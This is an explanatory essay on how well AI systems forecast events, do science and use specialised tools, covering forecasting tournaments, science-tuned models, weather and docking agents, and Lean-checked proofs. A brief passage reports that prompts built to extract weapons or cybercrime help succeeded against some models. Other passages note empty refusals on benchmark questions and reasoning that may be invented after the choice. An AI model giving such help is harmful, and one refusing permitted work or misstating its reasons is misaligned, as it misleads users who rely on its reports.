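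Because people and machines answered different questions, the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, shows how this works for market questions. The superforecasters' Brier score on the 57 that had been settled was 0.0830, and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. The institute then adds the market's average error across all questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to a scale on which higher is better:

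100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the same day. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported scores of 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI. The superforecasters' score later fell, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the market's average error rose. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are from the same day.

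ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Submitting that price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, and three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better. Of 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the other entrants' research tools, typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

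Both Cassi and the superforecasters saw the market prices, so the prices do not undermine the comparison between them. However, a respectable score on market questions is weak evidence that a model can forecast without market prices. Someone who wants a probability for a question that no market covers, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt, should test the system without prices.

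### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus hides its experts' forecasts from the bots, so they cannot copy them. The experts are ten "Pro" forecasters, whom it selects for their record and for explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026 they had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had the last hour and a half. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using other questions, to avoid favouring those that happened to do well against the Pros. It then took the median forecast of each team for yes-or-no questions and compared the two. If the answer was Yes, the bots' score was

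100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

For example, a score of −20 means the bots gave about 49% to an event that happened and the Pros gave it 60%. With the same forecast from the Pros, a score of −0.26 means the bots gave it 59.8%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for each season in which the two teams competed.

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
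|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December, is the closest so far, though the change since spring could easily be due to chance. Neither 2026 result proves that the teams are equal. With only 99 shared questions in spring, the plausible range was −4.9 to +2.4. The Pros beat the bots on 64% of those questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins.

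The best individual forecasters are still human. When Wilson ranked people and bots together, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten in summer, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining the bots' forecasts helps only if the bots are good. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.1.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament where people and bots compete against each other. A bot from the company Preseen finished third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. By November, Alexander was writing that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions, though the comparison with the Pros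 supports "equal" better than "beat".

### Numerical series

Language models have no strong specialised competitor in forecasting one-off events, but they have several in forecasting series such as monthly unemployment or daily electricity demand. Simple statistical methods, which predict the next value from recent values and recent errors, need little computing power and are hard to outperform. Newer specialised networks such as Chronos and TimesFM learn from many different series and can forecast series they were not trained on. They are far smaller than the leading language models.

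Researchers have also tried to use language models to forecast time series. One method, LLMTime, writes the past values as text, with spaces between the digits so that the model processes each digit separately, and has the model continue the sequence. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that such forecasts can change sharply after small changes to the input and can be less accurate than statistical forecasts. Another method makes the language model one component of a larger network. Time-LLM, for example, cuts a series into short segments and trains a new layer to translate them into the numerical form that the language model uses for words, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

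The survey describes an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see whether that part contributes anything. Researchers took several forecasters built around language models and removed or replaced the language model. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. Smaller networks trained from scratch could also beat the pretrained language models with less computation. The result suggests that the forecasters' accuracy came from the parts around the language model.

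A later, larger study found that language models do help, and attributed the earlier, opposite result to testing on too small a scale. The two studies used different procedures, so they do not settle the question. Xu and colleagues want a comparison that changes only the language model and keeps the data, preparation and tuning the same. It would also need useful text, because a benchmark made only of numbers gives a language model little chance to use its knowledge. Even with text, the gain may not come from the text's meaning, since in some systems meaningless filler improved the forecasts just as much.

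The survey finds that language models have no established advantage yet over specialised models in predicting how a series of numbers will continue. It lists weather among the fields where specialised models set a high standard, and the AI models at ECMWF and NOAA are examples of such models.

Language models also do well on numerical questions in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in preliminary results, and Metaculus's bot team beat the Pros on numerical questions in spring, though on a small sample. But these tournaments compare machines with people, who have limited patience for looking up hundreds of past values. Beating a superforecaster at predicting next month's inflation rate does not show that a language model would beat a good statistical program.

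### Which questions suit which system

A specialised or statistical model works better when there is a long record of past values, the process behind it is fairly stable, and the forecast has to be repeated often. A language model is more useful when there are few precedents and much of the evidence is in words. For example, a government may announce a tariff weeks before it affects price data, and a model that uses only past prices will miss the announcement. Many practical problems call for both kinds of model. A shop's sales follow a weekly pattern that a statistical model can learn, but the dates of next month's promotions may exist only in an email. A language model can extract those dates for the statistical model to use.

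The subject of a question is a less reliable guide to how accurate a forecast will be. Eleven of the 12 models Lu tested had better Brier scores on politics than on economics. This may reflect a weakness with numbers, since many of the economic questions were about whether a figure would fall within a narrow range, but the economic questions may also have been harder.

About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A conditional question might ask how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought that models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. Policymakers often care most about conditional questions, so a good tournament score is not enough reason to rely on a bot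 for policy advice.

### When a probability proves badly wrong

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI did solve one, so the forecast's Brier score was (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible. A single miss does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence that the forecasts are unreasonable. Alexander says that leading forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, although some experts doubt that there is a real anomaly.

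When a bot makes a bad forecast, a complete record of the run can help its owner find out why. The search results show whether the bot missed an important article, and the written reasoning may show that the model misread the rules for settling the question. If four of the five runs gave 40% and one gave 5%, the fault may lie in how the bot combined them. The owner can also add a missing article and run the forecast again, if the same version of the model is still available. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged throughout the spring season but let other entrants update theirs, so the results for one of those bots may come from several versions.

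The written reasoning is the least dependable part of this record. Xu and colleagues point out that an agent can reach a conclusion that its earlier steps do not support, which is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody can check the answer at the time. With a statistical model, an analyst can change one input and calculate exactly how much the forecast changes. Errors are even harder to diagnose when a bot relies on a market price. If it forecast 5% mainly because the market price was 5%, the mistake began with the traders, and the price does not show their reasons.

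## Language models tuned for science compared with general ones

Some developers have tried to make language models more reliable on science by training them on scientific text. Meta's Galactica, released in November 2022, was an early and well-known attempt. Meta trained it on papers, textbooks and online forums, using special symbols to mark citations and formulas. Users found that it wrote fluent scientific prose containing false statements and invented references, and Meta took down the public demonstration within days. The weights stayed available, so researchers could still test the model years later.

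### What the tuning changes

Galactica was trained on scientific text from the start. Most later science models begin as general models that others have trained. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of adapting them. SciLitLLM, for example, is based on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. Its developers continued the pre-training on about 12.7 billion tokens of textbooks and journal articles, mixed with 11 billion tokens of general text. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of scientific questions and instructions.

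Tuning a language model for science changes its training data, but the model still learns by predicting text, whether or not the text is correct. Users can still ask it anything, so it is as general as before by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition.

Tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge, because it changes the weights that store that knowledge. For example, when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen on proteins, it got worse at general academic questions.

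### Older science models against commercial ones

*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compared four science models (Galactica, SciGLM, Darwin 1.5 and FORGE) with three general ones (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout). It tested them on knowledge, resistance to misleading changes of wording, safety and research ethics. The researchers work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which built FORGE, so they had no obvious reason to favour the general models.

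The general models did better on most measures. On open-ended chemistry questions, scored from 0 to 1, the three general models averaged between 0.64 and 0.95, while FORGE, the best science model, averaged 0.49 and Galactica 0.30. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and graded the responses, which may have helped o4-mini, another OpenAI model. However, the other two general models also beat all four science models.

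Some of the gap reflects how well the models follow instructions. The ethics test asked whether a piece of research was ethical, yes or no. The general models were right at least 96% of the time in every category. Darwin scored 52% to 68%, but 79% to 96% when it was first given two worked examples. Two examples are unlikely to have taught it much about ethics, so it probably learned what kind of answer the test required.

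The two methods of detecting made-up content disagreed. One checks for contradictions among a model's repeated answers to the same question. In chemistry, it flagged 7% of o4-mini's answers, 23% of Claude's and 54% of Galactica's. The other compares each answer with the reference, and it flagged 39%, 91% and 68% of the same models' answers, respectively. Claude ranked second best of the seven models by the first method and worst by the second. One possible reason for the disagreement is that a long answer can contain true statements that the reference lacks.

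The safety results were mixed too. Prompts designed to extract help with chemical weapons, biological weapons or drugs worked 92% of the time on SciGLM and never on o4-mini. For cybercrime, similar prompts worked more often on Claude (41%) and Llama (53%) than on Galactica (17%). Herron and colleagues suggest that Galactica may know less about cybercrime.

These results would have helped a laboratory choose a model in 2025, but they are weak evidence of the effect of scientific training because the models also differ in size, age and amount of training data. SciGLM and Darwin are small, with 6 and 7 billion parameters. Galactica has 120 billion, more than Llama 4 Scout's 109 billion, so size alone doesn't explain its poor results, but it is much older. FORGE was trained on 257 billion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on roughly 40 trillion, about 156 times as many.

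### Tuned models and the models they came from

Abu Ahmad and colleagues removed most of these differences by comparing each of seven tuned models with the general model it came from, which has the same size and original training. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, from engineering to philosophy, and then listed references to support it.

To check the paragraphs, a program split them into separate claims, and a language model judged whether a survey article on the topic supported each one. The score is the share of supported claims, with a penalty for paragraphs that make very few. For the references, the team looked up every title in CrossRef, a large index of publications. If a model gives *n* references and *v* of them exist, its citation score is

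2PR / (P + R), where P = v/n and R = min(v/5, 1).

The 5 is the typical number of references across all models, and it stops a model from scoring well by giving only one safe reference. If a model lists eight references and four of them exist, P = 0.5 and R = 0.8, so the score is about 0.62.

The table gives average scores before and after tuning. The last column counts the topics the study recorded as abstentions, meaning the model gave no usable list of references.

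| Tuned model (starting model) | Supported claims | Citation score | Abstentions on references (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciLitLLM 7B (Qwen2.5) | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 | 1 → 230 |
| SciLitLLM 14B (Qwen2.5) | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 | 1 → 40 |
| S1-Base 8B (Qwen3) | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 | 3 → 110 |
| S1-Base 32B (Qwen3) | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 | 3 → 304 |
| OpenScholar 8B (Llama 3.1) | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 | 5 → 21 |
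| SciTulu 7B (Tulu 2) | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 | 1,223 → 91 |
| SciTulu 70B (Tulu 2) | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 | 7 → 7 |

The citation score fell in all seven pairs. This is the firmest result, because a person who checked 115 references by hand agreed with the program on 90% of them. But the score does not measure relevance, and ten of the 35 real references in that check had nothing to do with the topic.

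The share of supported claims fell in five pairs and hardly changed in the other two, but this measure is much less trustworthy. Its agreement with human judges was only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The judges agreed with one another at 0.30. A second measure, which checked claims against web searches, matched the judges better (0.27), although the judges had relied mainly on the same search results. The team had the resources to run it on only three pairs. The score fell clearly for one tuned model, fell slightly for another, and rose for OpenScholar, which its developers built to work with a search tool. The study is therefore good evidence that tuning made references worse, but weaker evidence that it made the text less accurate.

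Five of the tuned models abstained more often on references, but this doesn't show that they were more careful to avoid inventing them, because the count includes any output from which the program could extract nothing. SciTulu 7B abstained less than its starting model yet averaged only 0.2 references per topic, because it tended to copy back the two examples in the prompt. Abstentions also don't explain the lower citation scores. Even if all 304 of S1-Base 32B's abstentions scored zero, its average on the remaining topics would be about 0.26, still far below the 0.373 of its starting model. No model abstained on more than six topics when writing the paragraphs.

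Abu Ahmad and colleagues also conclude that tuned models have lower internal confidence but use more assertive wording. They measured internal confidence by the probability a model gave to the words it produced. Both differences appeared in the tuned models as a group, but the difference in wording was slight and the pairs varied. Confidence fell in the four pairs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in the three larger ones. The wording became more assertive in four pairs and less so in two.

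### Questions about experimental data

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEE, a benchmark of 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Many require a model to read a spectrum, a microscope image or a gel from a real experiment. Four science models averaged 25.0%, compared with 37.3% for 24 general models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 54.9%.

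All four science models belong to one series, Intern, so the result may reflect one developer's methods rather than scientific tuning in general. Their scores, calculated from their error counts, are 16.3%, 22.0%, 29.0% and 32.8%. The benchmark comes from Alibaba, and three of the general models are Alibaba's own Qwen models. The benchmark counts refusals as errors, so the general models' average partly reflects safety filters. In the run that Han and colleagues used to analyse mistakes, Claude Opus 5.5 gave 500 empty refusals and 274 wrong answers.

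The types of error are more informative than the averages. Han and colleagues had language models classify every error by its main cause, and experts reviewed the results. Answering from familiar scientific knowledge instead of what the image shows accounted for about 40% of errors in three of the four Intern models, compared with a median of 21.5% across all 28 models. A model trained on a lot of chemistry may be more likely to answer as if a spectrum looked the way such spectra usually do. But the figure for the fourth Intern model, Intern-S2 Preview-397B, was only 24.3%, so scientific tuning doesn't always have this effect.

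### Size, age and GPT-Rosalind

Size and age may explain part of the SEE gap. Two preview versions of Intern-S2, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, scored 22.0% and 29.0%. But size alone is not enough, because the older Intern-S1 Pro, with about a trillion parameters, scored only 16.3%. Neither factor can explain the paired results, because each tuned model had the same size and origin as its partner and still gave worse references. However, those tuned models came from groups that mostly worked with other developers' weights and much smaller budgets than the leading companies.

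OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a counterexample from a leading company. OpenAI made this life-science model by training its general model, GPT-5.5, further on biology (*GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The table gives percentage scores on four tests that OpenAI designed. The first three rows are from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* and the last is from LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*.

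| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1 | 27.5 |
| Genomics analysis (GeneBench) | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| Laboratory procedures (LabWorkBench) | 55.8 | 63.2 |
| Broad research tasks (LifeSciBench) | 25.7 | 36.1 |

The first two gains are small, though GPT-Rosalind also used 31% fewer tokens in genomics. An earlier version was similarly uneven, beating GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 research tasks in the public benchmark LABBench2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind*.

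Part of the improvement may come from refusing fewer questions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind not to refuse advanced biology questions, which GPT-5.5 may sometimes refuse. If GPT-5.5 refused some test questions, GPT-Rosalind could score higher without being any better at biology. A fairer comparison would report refusals separately or count only the questions that both models answered.

Even so, the results show that scientific tuning does not have to make a model worse. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind's abilities outside biology stayed about the same. Unlike outside groups, though, OpenAI knows what GPT-5.5 was trained on and can repeat parts of that training. GPT-Rosalind is also not a substitute for specialised software. In a test of designing DNA sequences that bind particular proteins, it fell well short of OpenAI's target of beating Ledidi, a free design program, 80% of the time.

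Outsiders have had limited opportunity to check these claims. OpenAI first gave access only to approved organisations in a research preview, then opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for university laboratories in October. Two weeks later, the company published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for a newer version. A university that began testing in mid-October may therefore have tested a model that was about to be replaced.

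### Silent updates and retired models

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that hosted models are unsuitable for most research on how language models behave. Their first reason is that the same name can refer to different systems over time. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT regularly, has not always released changes to all users at once and, at least in the past, has not always announced them.

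An update can greatly affect a published result. On a test of whether numbers are prime, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the test contained only prime numbers. GPT-4 had gone from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", so its score fell sharply even though both versions were probably guessing. A researcher who saw only the March result would have concluded that GPT-4 could identify primes.

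Nobody can now repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has retired them. Recording a model's name and the date of each run is still worthwhile, mostly because later readers can then see when they should not expect the same behaviour.

For several hosted models in the SEE benchmark, Han and colleagues could not verify which revision had produced the answers. They also had two sets of results for GPT-5.5, one with 461 correct answers and one with 477, and could not confirm the reasoning setting for the set they published. The two sets differ by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring models in the ranking.

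A second difficulty is that a hosted product may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the language model. If the product's score on chemistry questions falls, the model may be worse, or a new filter may be blocking questions about toxic compounds. Users can't separate the parts to find out which. Michaelov and colleagues add that most hosted services don't reveal the full set of probabilities behind each answer. A probability given in the text of a reply need not match them.

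They accept hosted models when the result can be checked without the model. Anyone can check the steps of a mathematical proof, for example, even after the model that found it is no longer available. They also accept hosted models for showing that a task is possible, because one success is enough, and for studying how popular chatbots affect people, because that research has to use the products people use.

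The argument is most convincing for claims about the models themselves. Michaelov and colleagues go further and argue that reported performance alone is generally not a good reason to prefer a closed model. This is too strict for a scientist who only wants a good suggestion to test in the laboratory, but it is a fair warning for someone who uses a chat model to classify 10,000 abstracts and publishes the totals, because readers may be unable to run the system that produced them.

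### Downloaded weights or a hosted service

Researchers who download a model's weights can keep running the same network without the risk of silent updates. Their results can still change with the processor, the software and the precision with which the computer stores the weights, and many programs choose each word partly at random. Researchers need to record these settings, share their code and keep a copy of the weights, since the original download may disappear. Downloading the weights doesn't solve the problem of leakage either, because developers often release them without the training data.

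Running a model takes equipment and skill, but the computing time can be modest. Abu Ahmad and colleagues ran 16 models on all 2,500 topics in about 530 processor-hours. Laboratories without suitable computers can rent access to open models from hosting companies. They then depend on the host to run the stated version, but can move to another host or to their own machines if the host stops doing so.

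Hosted services are easier to repair because the provider can correct a fault for every customer at once, and customers need no technical knowledge. But customers have to wait for the provider to act, usually can't inspect the repair, and may find that it has changed something they relied on. A laboratory can check whether earlier error rates still hold by regularly rerunning a few hundred questions with known answers, especially after an announced update, though this won't reveal what changed.

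The owner of a downloaded model can try to fix a fault without waiting, by changing the instructions or fine-tuning the weights. Fine-tuning calls for caution, because in the paired study, tuning meant to improve scientific work made references worse. If the owner does nothing, the fault remains. Meta took Galactica's demonstration offline in 2022, but this did not change the weights. When Herron and colleagues tested the model in 2025, its open-ended answers received the lowest grades of the seven models in each of the four sciences.

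## General-purpose models working with specialised software

A language model can help with meteorology or chemistry without being good at either, by running specialised software. In some systems, the model chooses a specialised tool, runs it and interprets the result, which adds new sources of error. In others, the model produces an answer and a specialised program checks it. This can remove errors, but only in fields where a program can test whether an answer is correct.

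### Zephyrus: a language model with weather tools

FourCastNet takes in maps and returns maps, so it can't answer a question written in words, such as which country will have the strongest winds tomorrow. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that can. The agent is a language model with five tools: an archive of past weather, a program that converts place names into coordinates, an AI weather model called Stormer, a simple physics-based climate simulator, and a table of historical averages and extremes.

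The language model receives the question and instructions for every tool, then writes a short program. A server runs the program and returns the result or an error message. The model then either answers or writes another program, for up to 20 rounds. For the question about wind, it would run Stormer, find the grid points in each country and compare the highest wind speeds.

The team tested five language models from 2025 on 2,230 questions. GPT-5 Mini did best, getting 61.2% right with tools and 17.0% without them. The five models got between 76% and 91% right on easy questions, such as looking up a past temperature, but between 14% and 38% on hard ones, such as detecting extreme weather or writing a forecast report. The best system's written reports scored only 0.27 out of 1 for how well their claims agreed with those in expert reports.

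One failure shows how a series of reasonable-looking steps can lead to a wrong answer. The agent had to determine whether extreme weather would develop in the 42 hours after a morning in December 2003. It ran Stormer and looked for very low pressure combined with winds of at least 25 metres per second, but the winds reached only about 21. It loosened the criteria and again found nothing. It then compared the lowest pressure anywhere on the globe with historical values, found it unusually low and concluded that there was a storm over the Bering Sea. No land lay within the area of strong winds, so the agent tried some nearby places and named Alaska and eastern Russia as being at risk. The correct answer was a storm across the southern United States, which the agent never examined because its code looked only at the deepest low on Earth. The test case was also flawed, because the reference answer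 put the American storm 42 to 66 hours ahead, just after the period in the question.

Varambally and colleagues also suspect that the agent sometimes picks the wrong tool, using the climate simulator for short forecasts even though the instructions recommend Stormer. When they removed the simulator, accuracy rose on two kinds of forecasting question. This is weak evidence, because the reported percentages suggest that each rise came from one more correct answer (eight instead of seven out of 21, and three instead of two out of six).

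### Turning a forecast into words

The last step of such a chain is to describe the result in words. Higgins, Mamalakis and Agarwal (2026) tested this step separately in *SynopticBench*, at the University of Virginia. They gave AI models maps of a physics-based forecast, with a box around one area, and asked for a discussion like those the National Weather Service's local offices publish several times a day. They compared the models' discussions with what the forecasters had written.

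Ordinary measures of text similarity count shared words, so they can miss a serious error. In one case, the forecasters described a ridge of high pressure over South Carolina, but the model described a trough of low pressure over the south-east. The similarity scores hardly differed from those of a correct discussion. The team therefore devised a score that multiplies two numbers. The first is the share of pressure systems, across both texts, that have a counterpart in a related place in the other text. The second falls as the balance of highs and lows among those counterparts differs between the texts. If half of the systems have a counterpart and all of these are highs in both texts, the score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The case in which the model described a trough instead of a ridge scored zero.

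The simplest baseline copied a random old discussion from the same office and month. The table gives average scores for single offices and for all offices combined.

| | Single office | All offices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, tuned on past discussions | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Random old discussion | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Nothing beat the old discussions across the whole country, but all four of the team's tuned models beat them for single offices. The results also depended heavily on the measure. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on three of the four text-similarity measures, but first by a wide margin when another Gemini model graded the discussions.

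The study probably understates what general models can do. A model loses marks for correctly mentioning a weather system that the forecasters left out. The published prompt also describes the shading on the maps as rainfall, but the paper describes it as temperature. A tuned model could learn to ignore this mistake, but Gemini had only the prompt to rely on. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also no longer Google's best model. Even so, UVA Research News' *Can AI Explain the Weather?* (2026) reports the team's view that AI-written discussions can't yet replace those written by meteorologists. Another AI system, presented in *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025), has GPT-4o write weather reports and rate its own confidence, but the developers left testing the reports' accuracy to future work.

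### AgenticPosesRanker: how a drug sits in a protein

Drug designers use docking programs to predict how a small molecule fits into a protein. The program generates many possible positions, called poses, and gives each a score. It usually finds at least one pose close to the real one, but often gives a better score to a less accurate pose. *AgenticPosesRanker* (Khiari, Mahmoud and Lill, 2026) tested whether GPT-5, using several separate physical measurements, could choose poses better than a docking program using its single score.

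The system runs the same set of tools on every pose, so GPT-5 can't pick the wrong tool. The tools list the molecule's contacts with the protein and measure how deeply it is buried, how far it is bent out of its relaxed shape, and whether any atoms overlap. They also count buried polar atoms, which lose contact with water and need a partner in the protein to compensate. Other programs combine these measurements into ratings. The system replaces each pose's name with a code so that GPT-5 can't guess the docking program's ranking from the name. GPT-5 then receives all the results at once, with about 7,800 words of guidance, and returns its choice, reasons, confidence and the weight it gave each measurement.

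The researchers chose ten cases with 162 poses in total. The docking program Smina had ranked the best pose first in exactly five of them, so it scored five out of ten by design. GPT-5 also got five right, keeping four of Smina's correct answers and correcting one of its mistakes. Random choice would get about 8% right, so the system clearly used the measurements, but it was no more accurate than the program it was meant to improve on. GPT-5's five wrong choices were all more than 3 Å from the true position, and chemists usually want an error below 2 Å.

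GPT-5's stated confidence was no guide to its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 2 |
| Medium-high | 0 | 2 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 |

Khiari and colleagues rightly say that ten cases are too few to judge calibration. Still, half of the high-confidence answers were wrong, so a chemist would have needed to check them.

One of GPT-5's confident mistakes involved the enzyme carbonic anhydrase. It chose a pose 5.28 Å from the true position and left the correct pose, which Smina had ranked first, off its shortlist. GPT-5 had read the measurements correctly. The wrong pose had about twice the total contact quality, was more deeply buried (94% of its atoms against 75%) and had no overlapping atoms, while the correct pose had two overlaps. Khiari and colleagues think the tools lacked a good measure of how well the polar atoms of the drug and the protein match. The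 tools also do not score contacts with metals, which may matter here because drugs that block this enzyme usually attach to its zinc ion.

In another case, GPT-5 considered the correct pose and rejected it, partly because of faults in two tools. One ignored bonds that run through a water molecule, and the other counted atoms as exposed when they were barely over its cut-off. Across the five failures, the correct pose was about average on the main measurements, so no sensible weighting of those measurements would have favoured it in most cases. The researchers conclude that the tools limited the results more than GPT-5's reasoning did.

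This is convincing for the cases the researchers examined closely, but the study leaves some doubt about GPT-5's reasoning. GPT-5's stated weights mostly matched the measurements on which its chosen pose stood out, but this would also happen if it chose the pose first and made up the reasons afterwards. The researchers did not shuffle the order of the poses, so position may have influenced the choice. They also can't rule out having used some of the ten cases to refine the instructions.

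### Tracing an error through a chain of tools

Suppose that an agent chooses the right tool 97% of the time, the tool is right 95% of the time, and the agent reads the output correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole chain is right

0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 83%

of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, about 30 go wrong at the choice of tool, 49 in the tool and 92 at the reading. A perfect tool would raise the total only to 87%, and halving the reading errors would raise it to 88%. The errors may not be independent, however. If they all fall on the same difficult questions, the chain could be right as much as 90% of the time, and if they never coincide, it is right 82% of the time. The developers therefore have to test the whole chain as well as its parts.

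When an agent's answer is wrong, a good record can show which step failed. For example, a user might ask for tomorrow's strongest wind in Boston and get an answer of 12 metres per second, but the wind reaches 22.

| What the record shows | Where the error is |
|---|---|
| The agent looked up the historical average instead of running a forecast | Choice of tool |
| It ran the forecast for Boston in England | Inputs |
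| The weather model predicted 12 for the right place and day | The weather model or its starting data |
| The weather model predicted 22, but the agent reported the value for the wrong hour | Reading of the output |

Distinguishing these cases requires the tool's name and version, its exact inputs, and its output before the language model interpreted it. Without that output, a bad forecast and a misread one look the same. An engineer can use the version and inputs to rerun the tool and check whether it gives the same result. Rerunning the language model is less reliable because it may answer differently each time or may have been updated without notice. The model's written reasoning can't replace these records because, as with forecasting agents, it may not support the conclusion. Khiari and colleagues could trace their system's failures because it saves its instructions, the tools' results,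 the reasoning and the final ranking for every run.

Another way to locate errors is to replace one part of the system with a perfect one. Varambally and colleagues replaced Stormer with a tool that returned the actual weather. Accuracy on medium questions rose from 60.5% to 83.2%, so imperfect forecasts had caused many of the errors on those questions. Accuracy on hard questions fell slightly, from 37.8% to 34.7%, and the researchers concluded that the language model could not use accurate forecasts to answer them.

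That second conclusion is doubtful. The paper attributes both results to the open model gpt-oss-120b, but several figures for the run with Stormer are identical to those it gives elsewhere for GPT-5 Mini. In three ordinary runs, gpt-oss-120b averaged 26.4% on hard questions. If that average is the right baseline, perfect forecasts helped on hard questions too, though about two-thirds of the answers were still wrong.

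### Mathematics: a program that checks the answer

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. If a step fails, Lean rejects the proof and reports where the problem is. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

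With a reliable checker, a model can be useful even if it is usually wrong. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The checker discards the failures, so the user never has to read them.

The first well-known AI successes with Lean came from specialised systems such as AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to write Lean proofs. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had first translated the problems into formal language. A year later, general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems, reading the problems and writing the proofs in ordinary language. Human experts then had to grade those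 proofs.

By late 2026, general models were solving research problems, and people were using Lean to check the results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its expected value. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

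Alpöge released this proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too many for referees to read. Yet the users and developers of Lean certified the proof the next day. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, but other results needed much less guidance. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt.

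### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to check that the statement means what they intended. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A correct formal version is that for every number N, there is a prime p larger than N such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "larger than N", the primes 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every N. Lean would accept this one-line proof, which is valid but shows only that at least one such pair exists.

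The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they handled this risk. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had examined. Volunteers copied it into a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. To check what was proved, a mathematician therefore only has to read a short statement and the definitions behind it, rather than 17 million lines of code.

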